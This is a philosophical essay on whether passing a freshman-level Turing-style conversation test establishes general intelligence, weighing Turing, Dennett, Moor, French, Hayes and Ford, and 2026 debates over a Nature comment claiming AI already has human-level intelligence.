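# Whether a freshman-level conversation test can establish general intelligence

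## What a conversation test is and what freshman level means

In a conversation test, human judges question a hidden respondent by text or speech and decide whether it is a person or a machine. The best known is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a way to discuss whether machines can think. Many people have since treated it as a test of general intelligence, meaning competence across most of the cognitive tasks that people can do, including learning new ones. A machine with that competence is called an artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

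How strongly a pass supports a claim of general intelligence depends partly on how hard the questions are. A judge might ask the witness (Turing's word for the hidden respondent) to prove a theorem, or might keep to topics an ordinary first-year university student could discuss. Passing at the easier standard is much less clear evidence of general intelligence.

### Turing's two formats

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A judge questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and must decide which is which. They ideally communicate by teleprinter, so that the judge can't identify them by voice. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly, and the woman tries to help the judge. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but saying that she is the woman helps little, since the man can say the same.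 Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the judge would decide wrongly as often as before.

Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers as *The Essential Turing* (2004), treats the man-and-woman game as the baseline for scoring the machine. Experimenters would run both games many times and compare the judges' errors. If judges went wrong in 40 out of 100 games between a man and a woman, they would have to go wrong about as often with the machine for it to pass. Some commentators have concluded that the machine must impersonate a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, because later in his paper Turing has a man play the human against whom the judge compares the machine.

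Turing liked typed questions because they separate intellectual abilities from physical ones and suit "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His examples were a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, a chess problem with mate in one move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes about thirty seconds to add the numbers and answers 105,621, which is off by 100, an error a person might make. Judges may not demand practical demonstrations, so a witness can claim to be very strong without proving it. Turing had beauty contests and races in mind for this rule, and a judge can still ask for intellectual work on the spot, such as a sonnet.

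Two years later he described a different format in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with Newman and other colleagues, broadcast on 14 January and repeated on 23 January. A jury replaces the single judge and faces one witness at a time. Each jury gives its verdict "quite a number of times", and some of the witnesses are human, so a jury cannot do well by calling everything a machine. The machine succeeds if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury. Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, quotes the broadcast as allowing the jury to ask "anything" and the machine to use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Turing wanted jurors with no expert knowledge of machines. According to Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, this was partly because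 he expected experts to explain away any intelligence they met.

Turing did not define thinking in either format, and on the radio he expressly declined to. He also conceded that a machine might think in a way so unlike a person's that it would lose the game. Copeland concludes that success is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, much as breathing unaided is sufficient for being alive though some living patients cannot do it. The dispute is over whether passing is enough to show intelligence.

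### Two-party and three-party tests

Experimenters have turned Turing's formats into two designs. In a three-party test, one judge questions a human and a machine at the same time and then says which is the human. The usual measure is the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge mistakes it for the human. A judge who cannot tell them apart will pick the machine half the time, so the win rate expected by chance is 50%.

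In a two-party test, the judge questions a single witness and says whether it is human or machine. The results are harder to interpret because some judges are trusting and others suspicious. Suppose judges call a machine human in 60% of conversations. If they call real people human in 62%, they can barely tell the two apart, but if that figure is 95%, they can tell them apart quite well. A two-party result therefore means little unless the experimenters also report how often judges called the human witnesses human.

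In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues consider the three-party design more demanding. It is also the only one for which Turing gave an explicit benchmark. Researchers have tried both designs on large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. The results conflict, but in one three-party trial judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human, according to *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025).

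### Turing's prediction

In 1950 Turing also made a prediction that some people have since mistaken for a pass mark. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) to play the imitation game very well. He thought an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

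The sentence opens with "I believe" and comes from a passage where Turing gives his own opinions before answering his critics. It is a forecast of what computers would manage by about the year 2000. He had already explained how to score the game, by comparison with the man-and-woman version, and that rule does not use the 70% figure. It would also be an odd pass mark, because a judge who is right 70% of the time is still recognising the machine well above the 50% expected from guessing. In an earlier article, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), Gonçalves likewise takes the sentence as a statement of belief. Gonçalves also observes that Turing never said how many judges to use, which anyone running a statistical test would have to decide.

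In 2014, this misreading led the organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. It had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, just over the 30% error rate that the forecast implies. Temtsin and colleagues object that the organisers had turned a prediction into a criterion. They add that the chatbot's character, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, may have made the judges more forgiving of its poor conversation. Turing expected a thorough test to take much longer to pass. IEEE Spectrum reports that in the 1952 broadcast he thought it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

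### The freshman-level standard

"Freshman-level" describes how hard the questions are. A freshman-level conversation has three features. The first is a wide range of topics. The judge may move from history to arithmetic to a quarrel between roommates and back. Early contests for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition that began in 1991, lacked this range because judges had to keep to a single announced topic, as Stuart Shieber explains in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

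The questions, by contrast, are shallow. They stop about where an introductory course would, and a sensible answer in ordinary words is good enough. Kabbach (2025) argues in *Normality and the Turing Test* that the imitation game concerns average human intelligence, mistakes included, rather than exceptional intelligence. If that is right, Turing's own target was similar, and a brilliant answer could count against a machine because ordinary people seldom give one.

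Finally, the standard does not require expertise in any subject. Most adults know at least one thing well, such as a trade, and a judge could fairly expect an adult witness to discuss it in depth. A first-year student usually has no such expertise, so the witness can pass with introductory knowledge of every field. In this respect the standard is easier than Turing's game, in which the judge could question the witness on any subject in as much depth as they liked.

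Four questions that fit the standard:

- Why does Australia have summer in December?
- A shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. Is it back where it started?
- When, if ever, is it right to break a promise to a friend?
- You burn the dinner and your guest remarks that at least the smoke alarm works. What does the guest mean?

Two that exceed it:

- Prove that every group with 15 elements is cyclic.
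- A patient on warfarin starts taking fluconazole. How would you change the dose, and when would you test the blood again?

Mathematics students tend to learn the proof in an abstract algebra course in their second or third year, and the dosing question requires clinical training. An ordinary freshman could answer neither, and could say so without arousing suspicion.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used a similar standard in a well-known forecast. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that within two or three years a model might seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. Patel asked why such a system would not then replace people at work. Amodei answered that its skill might still fall short of what matters most, and that companies take time to fit new tools into their routines. When they met again in 2026,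 Patel said that the forecast had come true but that he felt unsatisfied, because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei did not think that AI was "basically at AGI" either. Both accepted that machines had roughly met this conversational standard, but neither thought this settled whether machines had general intelligence.

### What counts as general intelligence

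The question is difficult partly because researchers do not agree on what general intelligence is. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It*, Georgia Tech psychologist Anna Ivanova describes a panel where one speaker thought AGI might never happen and another thought it already had.

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* collects several competing views of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI. They called a system "emerging" AGI if it at least equals an unskilled human at a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills, and they placed the chatbots of the time at that level. The psychologist Alison Gopnik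 rejects the whole idea of AGI, arguing that different problems require different abilities and that some of these abilities conflict.

A more recent argument from the University of California San Diego uses human ability as the standard for general intelligence. As Johnson describes it in a university article, general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no person has either. In this argument, the bottom tier of evidence, called the "Turing-test level", covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, while a higher tier covers expert feats such as gold-medal results at olympiads. A freshman-level conversation provides evidence for the bottom tier but almost none for the higher one.

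The choice of definition can decide whether a conversation test establishes general intelligence before anyone runs one. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists the families of definition that the DeepMind researchers found in the literature, and one of them equates AGI with passing the Turing test. A pass proves AGI by that definition, but it is at best indirect evidence under OpenAI's, because talking with a judge is not the work that OpenAI's definition mentions. If AGI means competence across most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones, the answer is less clear, since a conversation samples only some of those tasks.

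### What it would take to establish it

To establish that a system is generally intelligent is to raise the probability of that claim close to certainty. How far a pass raises it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a pass is if the system is generally intelligent than if it is not. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is short:

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio

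If a system seems, before the test, to have a 20% chance of being generally intelligent, how much a pass raises that chance depends on how often other systems pass too. As an illustration, using numbers nobody has measured, 80% of generally intelligent systems might pass and 40% of other systems might, a likelihood ratio of only 2. Out of 100 such candidates, 20 are generally intelligent and 16 of them pass, along with 32 of the other 80. Generally intelligent systems therefore account for 16 of the 48 passes, so a pass raises the probability from 20% to 33%.

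Suppose 50% of generally intelligent systems pass a harder test, but only 1% of the others do. Ten of the 20 then pass, along with an average of 0.8 of the other 80, so the probability of general intelligence after a pass is about 93%. The likelihood ratio is 50. Half of the generally intelligent systems fail this test, but it is still far better at establishing general intelligence because so few of the others pass. Failing is only weak evidence against general intelligence, since it lowers the probability from 20% to about 11%.

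So the pass rate among systems without general intelligence matters more than whether the test feels difficult. The starting probability also matters, since someone who began at 1% instead of 20% would reach only about 34% after a pass on the harder test. This is one reason two people can watch the same conversation and reach different conclusions. Results from separate tests can also add up. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the San Diego argument: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." The results add up fully only if each test covers something new, and a second chat much like the first would mostly repeat the same evidence.

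There are three main views on what a pass at freshman level shows. Some people think open questioning is enough to establish general intelligence, because a system without broad competence would almost always fail when a judge can raise any subject. Others think a pass shows only imitation, because a system can learn to sound like a person without having the abilities its talk suggests. A third group thinks a machine has to show intelligence by doing work, which fits the computer scientist Andrew Ng's judgment in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that the original Turing test is "insufficient to indicate human-level intelligence".

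## The case that open questioning is enough

People who think open questioning is enough start from the range of abilities a judge can test just by talking. The judge can test another ability by asking another question, without any new equipment. Turing liked typed questions partly because of this range.

Turing also thought that questioning can separate understanding from rote learning. He described the viva voce, or oral examination, as the imitation game without the human competitor. Examiners already use it to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion" (Turing, quoted in Rapaport, 2026, *Has AI Succeeded?*).

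Turing imagined an examiner questioning a witness who has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's cheerful Mr Pickwick would hardly mind being compared to Christmas. The witness replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Each question depends on the answer before it, so a candidate who had only memorised remarks about the sonnet would soon run out of them. An introductory literature course would be enough preparation for this conversation.

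This view depends on the judge being free to ask anything. In Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), one character wonders whether the judge may really ask any question. "Absolutely," says another. "That's the whole idea!"

### Dennett's quick probe

Even an open conversation samples only a tiny part of what a person can do. Anyone who relies on it has to explain why a few good answers are evidence about the thousands of questions the judge didn't ask. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known explanation in *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted in 2004).

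Dennett took up René Descartes's 1637 argument that a machine might utter words but could not reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He thought Turing had relied on much the same idea, which Dennett called the quick-probe assumption. It holds that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things.

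Daniel Dennett explained the reasoning with a mock test for great cities. A city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a place that offers them all on an ordinary day will almost certainly have theatres, libraries, good shops and much else that the visitor never checked. A small town that knew what was on the list could pass by hiring some musicians, athletes and a chef, and renting a Rembrandt. An unrestricted conversation is much harder to rig this way because the questions are not known in advance.

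A single question can draw on a lot, as one of Dennett's examples shows. The judge tells the witness about an Irishman who finds a genie in a bottle and gets two wishes. He asks for a pint of Guinness and is delighted to find that the glass refills itself as he drinks. For his second wish, he asks for another one. The judge then asks the witness to explain the story and say whether anything in it is funny or sad.

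A good answer calls on several kinds of knowledge:

- Folklore: genies can grant almost anything, but the number of wishes is limited.
- Practical reasoning: someone with a glass that never empties has no use for a second.
- Psychology: most people would want more from a wish than beer, and a delighted man may not stop to think.
- Culture: the joke relies on a stereotype about the Irish and drink, which some listeners will find stale or offensive.

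The witness also has to see how these fit together, since the same facts support both a sad reading (a man wastes the chance of a lifetime) and the funny one. Dennett observed that even a child could get the joke. He required the machine only to know enough about people to explain why they would find it funny, not to be amused itself.

Dennett dismissed restricted tests. He had tried CYRUS, a program by the Yale researcher Janet Kolodner that answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state. CYRUS could say when Vance's wife had last met the wife of Israel's prime minister. But when Dennett asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, it could not answer yes or no, although it handled similar questions well. Dennett concluded that it is very hard to judge a system's whole competence from a sample of its performance, and very hard not to overestimate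 it. He called the unrestricted test "the only test that is of any theoretical interest at all". The computer scientist Oscar Firschein, summarising Dennett's essay for an AI mailing list in *Turing Tests* (1986), reported its two main conclusions, that the full test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions of it are everywhere.

For decades, chatbots without broad competence failed on ordinary questions, as Dennett expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes ten years of Loebner Prize transcripts in which unsubtle questioning easily exposed every program. But Dennett was confident partly because he thought the task was so huge that a computer was unlikely ever to manage it. He had no example of a machine that answered ordinary questions well and whose other abilities researchers could examine.

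### Strong evidence rather than proof

Dennett's argument does not depend on a pass being conclusive. Shieber (2004), introducing a collection of papers on the test, distinguishes philosophers such as Dennett, who accept the inference from a pass to intelligence as sound, from the philosopher James Moor, who considers a pass a convincing source of evidence.

In *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976), Moor saw the test as a good way to gather inductive evidence, which supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. He rejected the idea that Turing had defined thinking as success in the game. We cannot inspect other people's thinking, so we infer it from what they say and do, and Moor proposed to treat machines the same way. Conversation suits this purpose because a judge can use it to examine, directly or indirectly, nearly everything we would ordinarily count as evidence of thought, and can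 make the examination demanding.

Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that a computer's program and circuits explain its answers better than thoughts would, so we have no need to suppose it thinks. Moor replied that the two kinds of explanation need not compete. A complete account of someone's nerve cells would not show that the person had no reasons for what they said. That seems right, but it leaves open which programs' answers we should explain by thoughts as well. An inductive conclusion can also give way to new evidence, such as the discovery that a machine was reading out stored conversations, a possibility Ned Block made famous.

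In terms of the likelihood ratio, Moor claims that systems without intelligence would rarely pass. Whether that is true depends on who asks the questions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this condition explicit in 2002, in essays about his public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a machine would pass by 2029. Kurzweil argued that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would get a machine past a competent judge. Early chatbots deceived some users, but those users were not trying to catch them out.

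Dennett later made a similar distinction, which Rapaport quotes, between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". Rapaport adds that people who accept an AI-written answer at the top of a Google search are unknowingly acting as uncritical judges. Their acceptance is weak evidence of intelligence on Dennett's view or Kurzweil's, since both assume a judge who is looking for the machine's weak points.

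### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. The judge can ask about any subject, at any depth, and the witness cannot know in advance what will come up. **(A freshman-level limit weakens this premise.)**
2. Nothing could keep answering such questions as a person would unless it could also do very many other intelligent things.
3. The judge is competent and is trying to expose the machine.
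4. A system that can do so many intelligent things has general intelligence.
5. Therefore a machine that passes repeatedly very probably has general intelligence.

The freshman-level limit still lets the judge ask about "any subject", but no longer "at any depth". Premise 2 may still be true of unrestricted questions, but it doesn't apply to a pass on this test because the judge isn't asking them.

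Limiting the judge to freshman-level questions can make a system much more likely to pass without making it more capable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system can handle 90% of the questions an unrestricted judge might ask and 99.5% of freshman-level questions. Its chance of handling all 20 of a set of independently chosen questions is about 12% (0.9²⁰) with the unrestricted judge and about 90% (0.995²⁰) with the restricted one. The chance rises because the restricted judge can't ask most of the questions the system would fail.

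A defender can reasonably reply that the genie joke, the summer's day and the question that stumped CYRUS are all within a freshman's reach. The classic authors thought conversation was difficult for a machine because it required the ordinary knowledge that everyone shares and the ability to use any part of it at a moment's notice. They put little weight on expertise. If they were right, a freshman-level test keeps most of the original's difficulty.

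That answer was stronger in 1985 than it is now. Programmers then had to supply common knowledge piece by piece, and nobody could supply enough. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and textbooks, encyclopedias and online forums repeat introductory material most often. Individual freshman-level questions can still be unpredictable, but they draw on a fairly standard set of topics.

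The blog post *The flawed Turing test* illustrates the danger of preparing specifically for a test with students who impress an examiner on eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas, but less so once the examiner learns they have studied nothing else. The post argues that the first machines to pass will probably be designed for the purpose, but that it would be astonishing, and therefore good evidence of intelligence, if a machine built to track rats passed. Gonçalves reads Turing's own paper as setting a similar condition, that a machine should qualify by learning rather than by being engineered specifically for the test.

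Developers trained current language models on human conversation and on much of what a judge is likely to ask, but did not build them mainly to win imitation games. A freshman-level pass by such a model is therefore better evidence of general intelligence than a pass by a purpose-built chatbot, but weaker evidence than a pass by the rat-catcher.

### Kapor's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Kapor doubted that a machine could pass the test. He argued in his 2002 essay that people's bodies and surroundings shape what they know. He considered emotion at least as basic as thought, because feelings limit what a person can think. He also objected to Kurzweil's plan to have a machine acquire its knowledge largely by reading. In Kapor's view, people learn mainly from experience and add book learning to it. Much of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning that they cannot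 fully put it into words. He thought a machine could not get this knowledge from books, and that a competent judge would soon notice it was missing.

Kurzweil agreed that emotion was important, and regarded emotional intelligence as the most complex thing the human brain does. He expected engineers to reproduce it by working out how the brain produces it. He also expected the machines to have physical or virtual bodies, and to be able to learn through them as well as through books.

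Both men assumed the test would be very hard to pass, but they disagreed about whether engineers could build something that would pass it. Events have not closely followed either account. GPT-4.5, which outdid the human witnesses in one trial, did not grow up in a body or copy the brain's emotional machinery. It learned largely from text, a method Kapor thought would fail.

One explanation is that people have written far more about bodily and emotional life than Kapor assumed. Novels, diaries and medical forums contain many descriptions of toothache and grief, and a judge working by text can check only descriptions. Another is that the judges did not ask enough hard questions about these experiences. A freshman-level limit would have allowed such questions, since a freshman can discuss what it is like to wake up with a numb arm or to walk into a room just after an argument.

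If the first explanation is right, Kapor's objection no longer shows that a machine will fail the test, but it still gives a reason to doubt what a pass proves, because a machine could talk convincingly about experiences it has never had. It is less clear whether that counts against *general intelligence*. Someone who has never been to sea can learn a great deal about seasickness from books, and we would not think them less intelligent for learning it that way.

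### The 2026 *Nature* comment

The boldest recent case for machine intelligence is a comment that *Nature* published on 2 February 2026, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear" (title as given in Vannacci, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*). Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, the San Diego researchers whose tiers of evidence were described earlier, conclude there that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous).

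According to Johnson, their account of general intelligence requires breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within those domains and "not merely superficial engagement". They do not require a humanlike mind or superhuman abilities. They also set aside tests based on profit or speed, which they regard as possible results of intelligence and not part of it.

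Chen and colleagues describe a "cascade" of increasingly demanding evidence, which they compare to the way we judge one another. The first tier is conversation. The second includes olympiad feats and competent creative and practical reasoning, and the third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They consider the first two tiers already met and do not insist on the third, because few people would meet it either.

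The comment only partly supports the view that open questioning is enough. It accepts conversation as serious evidence but relies mostly on the second tier. Its definition of depth is also a reason not to rely on a freshman-level pass alone. Sensible introductory answers across many subjects are good evidence of breadth, but they come close to what the definition calls superficial engagement.

The comparison with people is the best reason to resist that conclusion. An hour's ordinary talk would be enough for us to accept that a neighbour is generally intelligent, and it may seem unfair to ask more of a machine. But we also know from long experience that a person who can discuss a broken promise and a burnt dinner can usually learn a new job, find the way home and notice a mistake. Researchers have to find out whether the same is true of a language model, and they can't do that through conversation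 alone.

Chen and colleagues also answer the standard objections that language models make things up and have no bodies. They answer the first by saying that people have false memories and biases and still count as intelligent. They answer the second by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires movement, but a poor one to Kapor's argument, because he had two decades of ordinary bodily life before his illness and never stopped having a body.

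### Replies to the comment

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, accepts that the best systems are not confined to one kind of task. Its larger objection is to the comment's question, in which Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The second term now carries requirements that the first does not. OpenAI's definition, for instance, concerns economically valuable work. A reader could therefore accept that a model has general intelligence in the comment's sense and still deny that AGI has arrived.

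Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to the evidence in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They argue that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Capraro adds, in a summary reproduced in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), that general intelligence originally meant robustness, generalisation and reliability, and that doing well on a benchmark is different from coping with something new.

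This criticism applies more to the second tier than to the first. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, while a judge in an open conversation can invent questions and follow them up. Someone who distrusts benchmarks therefore has a reason to prefer Dennett's kind of test, provided that the judge can go beyond familiar topics. The criticism also does not discredit everything in the second tier. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, by the same researchers, lists correct solutions to open mathematical problems among the achievements that people have misread as general intelligence. Such solutions may not show general competence, but they are hard to dismiss as gaming, since no answer existed for a model to learn. They are good evidence that a system can handle novelty in mathematics, and a freshman-level conversation would never have elicited them.

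Capraro's remaining objection is that completely different processes can produce the same behaviour. Vannacci makes a similar objection in a letter to *Nature*. The comment treats human minds and language models as black boxes and compares their outputs. Vannacci calls this symmetry fictitious, arguing that we formed the concept of intelligence by studying human minds, whereas engineers designed language models and know that they work by statistically predicting text.

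We learn less from that principle than Vannacci suggests. Bergen, one of the comment's four authors, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, and we can know what training rewards without knowing what a model has learned in order to do it. Still, there is a real gap in the case for open questioning, as the objection shows. The quick-probe assumption is that only a broadly competent system could produce the right answers. If some other process can also produce them, at least for the questions a freshman-level judge is likely to ask, the judge cannot tell from a pass which process was at work.

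## The case that a pass shows only imitation

Long before language models, philosophers suspected that a machine could win the imitation game without broad competence. Keith Gunderson made an early case for this in *The Imitation Game* (1964). In his example, a judge puts a foot through a hole in a wall, feels someone step on it, and has to say whether it was a man or a woman. An engineer then replaces one of the players with a box that drops a rock on the foot whenever the foot breaks a beam of light. The judge may guess no better than before, but nobody would conclude that rocks can imitate people, because the same result can have very different causes.

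Gunderson also objected that thinking covers many abilities and the imitation game shows only one. A salesman who demonstrates a vacuum cleaner only by picking up dust has not proved that it is all-purpose. Dennett's reply is to assume that nothing could pass the test without being able to do many other intelligent things. This is a good answer if the judge can ask anything, but a weaker one if the questions stay at freshman level.

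Some later critics thought the test too easy, because people see minds where there are none, while others thought it too hard, because it detects human quirks that intelligence does not need. Both can be right, since a trusting judge may pass a simple program and a well-prepared judge may fail an intelligent machine over something trivial. Another objection, to the test's method, is that a pass means only that the judge failed to find a difference.

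### Seeing a mind in a simple program

In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in what a user typed and turned the user's sentences into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can plausibly keep a conversation going while saying very little. Some users still responded as if the program understood them, a tendency that became known as the ELIZA effect.

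Rapaport gives an example in which the user pretended to be Hamlet. Near the end, ELIZA repeated a remark from earlier in the conversation, and by chance it fit what the user had just typed. The user replied, "How interesting! I never thought of that!" The user, not the program, had made the connection between the two remarks.

*Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* (Ball, 2025) reports that almost all the speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper dismissed the test. Ball's explanation is that Turing misjudged people, who see minds and intentions in mindless things "at the slightest provocation". If judges do the same, systems without general intelligence will pass more often and a pass will be weaker evidence.

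In his 2025 defence of the test, Gonçalves replies that Turing knew about this tendency well before ELIZA. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that playing chess against a machine feels like "pitting one's wits against something alive". He added that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Someone who has worked out the rules behind its behaviour will feel "little temptation to imagine intelligence".

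Turing chose ordinary judges partly because he expected experts to explain intelligence away. Researchers now call this tendency the AI effect. Once a machine can do a task, people decide that the task never required intelligence. Gonçalves thinks Turing also chose ordinary judges because they would show when public opinion about machines had changed, a change that experts might be too close to the subject to notice.

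This shows that Turing was not naive, but it only partly answers the objection. Ordinary judges avoid the experts' bias but are more prone to the ELIZA effect. Public opinion can also change without good grounds, so wanting to record the change is no reason to trust the judges' verdicts.

The three-party design is a better defence against the ELIZA effect. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot argues that a judge's readiness to see a mind should affect both hidden witnesses about equally, so over many games it gives the machine no advantage. Judges in the early Loebner contests were very suspicious, because they found it more embarrassing to mistake a machine for a human than the reverse. Researchers can check for the effect by entering ELIZA as a witness. If gullibility alone explained why machines pass, ELIZA would do as well as a modern model, but in a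 recent trial it did far worse than GPT-4.5. The ELIZA effect is a more serious objection to two-party tests and to the impressions people form in everyday use.

As Gonçalves reads Turing, a machine must qualify by learning, which also excludes a program like ELIZA. In a 1951 lecture, Turing warned against arranging a machine's education so that the machine automatically took on a form planned in advance, and called this "a gross form of cheating". Nobody scripts a language model's answers like that, but a persona prompt, which tells the model what kind of person to play, is a mild form of coaching.

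### Detecting human quirks

A more demanding judge could make the test too narrow. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) accepts that any machine able to pass would be intelligent. But he thinks only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass, so the test would miss every other kind of intelligence.

French imagines an island where the only flying animals anyone knows of are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats all fail. The philosophers' test is for flying like a local seagull. By the same reasoning, Turing's test is for thinking like a person, and perhaps like a person from the judge's own culture.

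A judge can expose a machine, French argues, with what he calls subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. The judge first puts the questions to a sample of people, then asks both witnesses and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the average. Many of them ask for a rating from 0 to 10:

- "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal
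- "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear
- "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star
- dry leaves as hiding places
- pens as weapons

Most people would find "Flugly" a sweet name for a bear, because it brings "snugly" and "cuddly" to mind and we are fond of ugly ducklings. It is a hopeless name for a film star. No dictionary lists the word, so a machine can't look up how people would react to it.

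French argues that nobody could draw a line between ordinary questions and those a critic might want to ban as irrelevant to intelligence, such as rating a name for a teddy bear, because both depend on the same associations. Bodies affect these associations too. A person with eyes on their knees would think quite differently about long trousers and crowded hallways, and *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) argues that typed questions can reveal even physical differences like this. Limiting the test to freshman-level questions removes specialist knowledge but leaves these human quirks in, because rating a teddy bear's name takes no expertise.

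In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied that a computer without a body could find these associations in text. His program measured how often words appeared near each other on web pages. According to a rebuttal, the program failed even on simple subcognitive questions because it ignored context and how the words were related.

Language models are far better at using context, and GPT-4.5's success is evidence against French's prediction that a machine without human experience would always fail. It does not refute the prediction, because French's judge has a sample of people's answers to 50 or 100 such questions, and an ordinary judge has none. But if a model can learn enough of these associations from text, a pass no longer shows that it has experienced the world as we do. That weakens French's reason for treating a pass as a guarantee of human intelligence.

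The objection that the test is too hard mainly weakens what we can conclude from a failure, and Turing had already conceded that an intelligent machine might fail. It gives less reason to dismiss a pass, unless the machine passed by mastering human quirks and little else.

### Failing to find a difference

*Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) argues that the imitation game is an experiment that succeeds by finding no difference, a design psychology students learn early to avoid. If the judge can't tell the machine from the human, either the machine is intelligent or the judge did not ask good enough questions. To know which questions are good enough, we need some idea of what intelligence is, a problem Turing had hoped to avoid.

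They illustrate this with the original game between a man and a woman. Research had found that American women tended to use more colour words than men, and to distinguish crimson from scarlet where a man would just say red. A judge who knew this could catch a man who didn't. Each new finding of this kind gives the judge another question, so the test has no fixed level of difficulty.

Hayes and Ford also object that the game tests only for complete success and rewards the wrong skill. They conclude that a machine built to win would be "an artificial con artist". To beat a human witness, it would have to make the real person look like the machine, monitor the impression it is making, and hide anything inhuman about itself. One Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed.

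The charge about complete success is too strong. A machine that wins 45% of its games is closer to passing than one that wins 20%, although the win rate measures how human a machine seems, not how intelligent it is. With enough games, researchers can also show that a particular group of judges does little better than chance, but that result doesn't tell us how other judges would do with other questions. This is especially a problem at freshman level, where the rules exclude many of the questions that might have revealed a difference.

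Gonçalves answers that Hayes and Ford treat a thought experiment as a laboratory design. Turing had been content with chess as a first test until 1949, when critics such as the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson insisted on language. Conversation and some of the game's odder features were thus concessions to his opponents. This is a good defence of Turing's paper, but it doesn't help anyone who cites an actual trial as evidence of general intelligence, because that person is using the game as an experiment.

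### The need to hide knowledge

Today's models can display far more knowledge than the person they imitate would have, a problem ELIZA never had. Turing expected a similar problem with arithmetic and wrote that a machine would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the judge. In 1952 he allowed the machine to pause before answering and to misspell words.

Knowing too much can count against both people and machines. In the 1991 Loebner contest, some judges took a woman for a machine because of her extensive knowledge of Shakespeare. Kabbach argued in 2025 that models like ChatGPT were unlikely to pass because their developers aim for exceptional performance, whereas Turing had told colleagues in 1943 that all he wanted was "a mediocre brain". Kabbach cites a study in which GPT-4 failed because it seemed too clever to be human.

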